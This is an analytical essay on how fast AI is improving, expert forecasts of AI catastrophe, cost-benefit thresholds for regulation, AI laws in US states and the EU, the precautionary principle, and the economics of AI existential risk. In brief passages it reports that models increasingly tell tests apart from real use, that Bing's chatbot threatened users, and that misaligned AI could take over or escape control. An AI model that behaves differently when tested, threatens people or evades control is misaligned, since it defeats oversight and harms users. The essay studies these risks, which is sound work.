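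### How fast AI is improving

The main measure of that rate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time. METR measures length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with more open-ended tasks and some that take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons on the original chart doubled every four months, or roughly eightfold growth each year, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

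*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

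Equal steps on the time-horizon scale don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

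A more important limit is that most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America describes two that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on several measures in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, but it too warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with hard-to-check answers.

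AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. This would matter a great deal if it continued, because Kapoor and Narayanan name recursive self-improvement as the development most likely to overturn their view of AI as a normal technology. But METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

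Even people who expect rapid change find it hard to forecast. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model on METR's tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to separate the best models, so the March estimate ranged from about 5 to 66 hours, which made it hard to tell how wrong her forecast was.

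### From rapid progress to catastrophe

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

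Both groups may still be too cautious. In the spring of 2026 they predicted that the 80% time horizon would reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

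| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 0.12% and 20% from the adversarial collaboration, because humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of the population, and the LEAP question leaves out a loss of control that kills few people. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts when the question set a lower threshold for harm. They put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

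People can expect AI to do good and still take the risk seriously. In the spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But the median expert still sees a one in ten chance of a global catastrophe this century if progress is rapid.

Evidence about the pace of AI changes the overall risk by changing how likely each scenario is. Suppose for simplicity that progress must be either slow or rapid, and that a reader accepts the LEAP figures for 2100. If the reader gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the total risk is 3.6%. If new results raise that to 80%, the total becomes:

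$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 8.4\%$$

The risk more than doubles, but it can't go above 10% however impressive the results are. To justify a higher figure, the reader would need evidence that capable AI is more dangerous than the median expert thinks, and scores on mathematics tests provide very little of that. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves people less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on that scale, and a time horizon can't settle that question.

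The superforecasters' mistake about AI capabilities doesn't prove that they were wrong about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. That comparison rests on only 38 questions, few of them about AI, but it gives neither side a reason to claim that the better forecasters agree with them. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Their estimates of risk were low because they doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, thought that killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and expected society to respond to the danger.

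But sceptics who relied mainly on the world changing slowly now have a weaker case. They gave a 30% chance of severe harm over a thousand years, spread fairly evenly, or roughly 3% per century. If AI reaches in decades the abilities they expected to take centuries, some of the risk they assigned to later centuries may fall in this one. They can still argue that it won't, for instance because powerful systems will be easy to control, but they need to support that with evidence about AI systems rather than the usual slow pace of change.

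## How much proof a decision needs

Two people can both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5% and still disagree sharply about whether that justifies strict rules. They disagree about how well the rules would work, how large their downsides would be and how bad the catastrophe would be, so a better forecast of its probability wouldn't settle the matter.

### A threshold for acting

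If there is a probability *p* of a loss *L*, the expected loss is *pL*. A measure that removes a share *r* of the risk prevents an expected loss of *prL*, and it is worth taking if this is more than its cost, *C*. Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the probability above which the measure pays:

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose a measure costs 10, halves the risk and protects against a loss of 1,000. The threshold is 10/(0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. The units don't matter as long as they are the same for the cost and the loss. The table shows how four people who all put the risk at 5% could reach different decisions.

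| What the person believes | Cost | Share of risk removed | Loss | Threshold | Take the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figures above are right | 10 | 50% | 1,000 | 2% | Yes |
| The measure would also delay valuable cures | 50 | 50% | 1,000 | 10% | No |
| Rival developers would mostly evade it | 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% | No |
| The loss includes all future generations | 10 | 50% | 10,000 | 0.2% | Yes |

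The person with a threshold of 0.2% will want the measure unless developers can show that the risk is tiny, while the two people with a threshold of 10% will oppose it until critics show that the risk is large. Each could say that the burden of proof is on the other side, and would be right if their own figures were right, so they would do better to argue about the figures.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert forecast for 2100 was a 2% risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity if AI progress is slow, and a 10% risk if it is rapid. A measure with a threshold of 2% would only break even if progress is slow, but would be well worth taking if it is rapid. This comparison holds only if the threshold was calculated for a loss as large as that catastrophe.

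### Side effects and the value of waiting

The cost of a measure must include everything people give up because of it, including the lives that a delayed cure would have saved. A measure can also cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. If enforcing a ban had a 1% chance of starting a war as bad as the AI catastrophe, the cost in the first row would rise by 10 (1% of 1,000), and the threshold would double to 4%.

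The formula also treats the decision as final, although people can often wait and learn more. Suppose an AI system is worth 100 if it is safe, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Its developer can first run a test that costs 10, catches every dangerous system and passes every safe one. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Choice | If the harm would be irreversible (a loss of 1,000) | If people could stop the harm early (a loss of 50) |
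|---|---|---|
| Never release the system | 0 | 0 |
| Release it now | 45 | 92.5 |
| Test it, then release it if it passes | 85 | 85 |

When the harm is irreversible, releasing the system now is better than never releasing it, but testing it first is better still. When people could stop the harm early, they can learn by using the system, and the test isn't worth running. This is largely why Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to catch and correct failures, want fewer restrictions than Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't expect this. In the irreversible case, even an imperfect test is worth running if it catches more than 20% of dangerous systems.

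Economists have reached similar results with more detailed models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that a society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and don't fall entirely on the people who cause them.

Waiting has risks of its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on a distinction between risk that builds up with time and risk that comes with progress. If nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and safe AI would end them, a ten-year pause would add about one percentage point of risk. On these figures, the pause would be worth it if safety research in that time lowered AI risk from 10% to 7.5%, but it would do more harm than good if researchers made little progress.

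A pause is therefore only as valuable as the work people do during it, and nobody knows how productive safety research will be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats this as its main uncertainty, and assumes that safety research needs the same computing power as research on more capable models. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes the argument that faster technological progress can also bring safety sooner. That depends on whether protection speeds up along with capability.

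### Who must show what, and to whom

Standards of proof in court can also come from comparing how bad each possible error would be. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, as they roughly are when two companies dispute a debt, the threshold is 50%, which matches the "preponderance of the evidence" standard.

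Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the maker. In the US, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress added the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in many other countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the US market by asking for better evidence of safety, without having to prove that it was harmful.

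Patients can also die while they wait for a good drug. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested that the FDA was too slow, and in 1992 the agency began letting companies sell drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, as long as they then confirmed the benefit with further trials. The FDA accepts weaker evidence at first because waiting is more dangerous for these patients.

Aircraft makers must likewise show a regulator that a new design meets safety rules before it carries passengers. Who checks the evidence matters as much as who supplies it. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the nose down. Regulators around the world then grounded the model.

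AI laws ask for less. The table compares them with these older systems.

| Field or law | Who must show what | To whom | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials | The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt | A judge or jury | The defendant goes free |
| Medicines in the US | The maker must show that a drug is safe and effective | The FDA, before sale | The drug stays off the market |
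| Airliners | The maker must show that the design meets safety rules | An aviation regulator, before passengers fly | The aircraft stays on the ground |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer must publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report assessments and incidents | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer may have to pay civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
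| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | The public, the state's emergency agency and its attorney general | Penalties of the same size as New York's |
| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | The provider of a very powerful model must assess and reduce its systemic risks | The European Commission | The Commission can impose fines, and can restrict or withdraw the model |

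The state laws are aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

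New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. The state can punish a company for breaking its own published plan, but the company writes that plan and so largely decides how much risk is acceptable. None of the three states requires a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a model, so an inadequate safety argument, such as the one METR found in Anthropic's risk report, wouldn't by itself keep a model off the market.

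A state also needs a way to find out whether a company is following its plan. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Illinois partly addresses this problem by having outside auditors check each year whether a developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

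A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would let auditors see unredacted documents and bar them from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting a fee that depends on the result. These rules would make the audits more trustworthy, but an auditor could still truthfully report that a company had followed every step of a plan that was too weak.

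The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company that counts as a large developer under the state laws. But providers don't need the Commission's approval before release, and the Commission must justify intervening. It can require measures against a systemic risk, for instance, only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The burden of proof therefore starts with the company and shifts partly to the regulator once the model is released.

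Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey said these EU powers could plausibly lead to the earliest government restriction on a model's release. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

### When an intervention is extraordinary

The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI justifies extraordinary regulation because even its developers don't know what dangerous abilities will emerge. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

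- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has happened or that someone has demonstrated.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product somebody else might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

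An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more of them it has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan also think a precautionary restriction is harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative, such as resilience, could deal with the risk.

A US government directive of 12 June 2026 is a possible example. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The executive branch acted on its own authority, and most of the people who lost access had presumably done nothing wrong. The state AI laws are much more ordinary, because legislatures passed them and they mainly require developers to disclose information.

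Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions would have to become steadily harsher. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and inspections, but it was feasible because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. The main techniques for building AI, however, are widely known. A government that tried to contain them might go on to license companies, restrict downloadable models and even control where researchers travel. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

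They also point to encryption software, which the US government once restricted because it might help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled back those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, few people would have known about the benefits they were missing.

The threshold formula can account for much of this higher bar. If gaps in a restriction cut the share of risk it removes from 50% to 10%, and the loss of liberty doubles its cost from 10 to 20, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. But someone who has already counted the loss of liberty as a cost shouldn't demand extra proof for the same reason.

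The three marks also fit some dangers better than others. When a terrorist misuses a model, the model's developer may be only indirectly responsible. When a model escapes its developer's control, the developer built what does the harm, so restricting the developer lacks the second mark. Nobody can demonstrate extinction before it happens, so every measure against it will be precautionary to some extent. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about escalating government powers is reasonable, but it is precautionary too, and it also needs evidence about how often such powers have grown and how often governments have given them up.

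### When precaution forbids every option

Supporters of strict AI rules often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Almost anyone can accept that. Under a strong form, no one should take an action that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe.

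The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. It would forbid releasing a medical AI system because the system might harm patients, but it would also forbid withholding the system because patients might die of diseases it would have caught. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others. New dangers and dramatic ones come to mind easily, while the patients who would have survived with a better diagnosis are hard to picture.

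One reply is to limit the principle to irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself has developed versions for irreversible and catastrophic risks. This needs a further limit, because every death is irreversible, including that of a patient who waited too long for a cure. A more useful version covers only harms from which a whole society could never recover. It would apply to systems that might permanently take control from people, but not to most medical tools.

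Even this narrower principle can apply to both sides. A worldwide ban might need so much surveillance that a government could use that surveillance to hold power forever, which could also be an existential catastrophe. Officials would then have to compare the two risks. They could also make the ban less dangerous, for example by giving it an end date and letting courts review it.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that extreme caution makes sense when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, the threatened outcomes are unacceptable but realistic, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Many people would say that AI meets the first two conditions. The third is more doubtful, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the further gains AI could bring.

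### Does the status quo deserve to be the default?

When the arguments on both sides are uncertain, people tend to leave things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check this tendency. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, we should ask whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they believe the present level is about the best, and they should explain why. If they can't, they may prefer it only because they are used to it.

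Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Some people think raising it with technology would be bad, but hardly anyone thinks lowering it would be good. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present average were exactly right. The reversal test doesn't prove that a change is good, since someone could answer that the transition would be disruptive or that the change has unknown risks.

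We can apply the test to the speed of AI development by asking people who oppose slowing down whether they would like to go faster. Andreessen might well say yes, which would pass the test. Someone who opposes both has to explain why the current speed is best, even though it results from competition, investment and the supply of chips, and nobody chose it for its effect on safety. We could also imagine that a chip shortage had halved the speed years ago. If the same person would then have opposed a return to today's speed, they are probably defending whatever speed they happen to have.

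The test also applies to people who want to freeze AI at its present abilities. If they wouldn't prefer to return to the abilities of 2022, they need to explain why AI should stop exactly where it is now. A fairly good answer is that people have lived with today's systems and survived, while nobody has experience with much more capable ones. But this answer is weaker if today's models have dangers that nobody has noticed yet, and it leaves open how much benefit to give up for safety.

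"The status quo" can mean either the present world or the present rate of change, and Whately's presumption against change would protect whichever one a person has in mind. We shouldn't prefer either one just because it is the status quo. A better reason to prefer an option is that it would be easier to reverse if it proved to be a mistake. Governments can usually end a delay, while a developer may be unable to recall a model that people have downloaded.

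### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make these choices before most of the evidence arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

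AI companies have already had to act without conclusive evidence. In 2025, several of them tested new models and couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies released the models with extra safeguards. They did this without waiting for proof that the models were either dangerous or safe. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work well and impose little burden. But models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so more testing won't necessarily end the uncertainty.

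In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would meet it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outsiders couldn't learn much from the incident.

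Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence and cost relatively little.

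This fits the threshold formula, in which a cheap measure needs less proof than an expensive one. It also fits the example of the test, which was worth paying for because the developer could act on the result. A report that no official reads, or that could never change a decision, has no such value even if it is cheap.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for gathering evidence and compared seven jurisdictions against them. They found that the US had fully met only one, by setting up an AI safety institute. The new state laws address several others, including published risk plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Illinois's audits partly address the goal of outside risk assessment, but they check compliance and don't directly assess a model's danger.

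The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues applied their high standard to highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues also accept caution about substantive rules. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence. They leave open how much evidence would justify a measure as drastic as the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

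Casper and colleagues also suspect that calls for evidence can serve to delay regulation, as they did in the tobacco industry. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green was right about tobacco, which was already on sale, so demanding more proof helped keep it there. With a new drug, the same demand keeps the product off the market. Demanding proof favours whatever will happen while people wait for it, which for AI in 2026 is mostly further development.

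### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists have tried to estimate both the losses and the benefits. US officials value a life at about $10 million when judging safety rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the catastrophe would strike within two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified. An earlier draft compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

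The 5% figure depends on how well the spending works. If the spending removed only a fifth of the risk, it would be worth about 1% of GDP a year. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% was justified even without counting future generations. So a person could reject every proposal to stop AI and still think the world spends far too little on making it safe.

Whether to build transformative AI at all is a harder question. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path to catastrophe into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (*p*₃), and that goals which start out good later go wrong and can't be corrected (*p*₄). Each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Doom can come from goals that are bad at the start or from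 goals that go bad later:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \left[\,p_3 + (1 - p_3) \times p_4\,\right]$$

If all four probabilities are 50%, a takeover has a 25% chance of happening and a 75% chance of ending in doom if it does, so the overall chance of doom is about 19%. The formula treats every misaligned takeover as a catastrophe, and Thorstad would probably object that a system's goals could be slightly wrong without being deadly. The formula also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would raise the total.

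Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. They don't estimate p(doom) themselves. In one version, the economy grows by 1.75% a year if AI doesn't take over and by 30% if it does, but a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. The planner gives less weight to later years, discounting them by 3% a year. The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value.

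| Risk aversion | What another doubling of wealth adds | Highest chance of extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As much well-being as the last doubling | 45% |
| 1.5 | Less than the last doubling | 0.28% |
| 2 | Much less than the last doubling | About 0.001% |

Raising risk aversion from 1 to 1.5 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160, even with the same assumptions about AI. When risk aversion is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. At 1.5 on Growiec and Prettner's scale, someone with a hundred times what they need to survive already has 90% of the greatest possible well-being, so even unlimited wealth would add little, but they could still lose everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individuals support, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

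The model gives odd results at the other end of the range. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 42 years after the takeover. At 1.5, the delay would have to be about 196 years. Discounting explains part of this, because at 3% a year, well-being a century from now counts for only about 5% as much as well-being today. Many readers will see the 42-year result as a reason to doubt the discount rate.

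The model also includes only the value of consumption, although the main benefit of AI might be longer lives. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reports Jones's earlier result that explosive growth is worth the existential risk only if risk aversion is close to 1 or people expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal. An optimist who values cures more than wealth can therefore accept more risk than the table suggests. But if AI could speed up growth without taking over, the planner would have less to gain from a takeover and should accept less risk than the table suggests.

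Growiec and Prettner warn that no such planner will make the decision. It will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, who seem unusually willing to take risks and may feel that their rivals leave them no choice. They might accept a gamble that most people exposed to it would refuse, even if everyone agreed on the odds.
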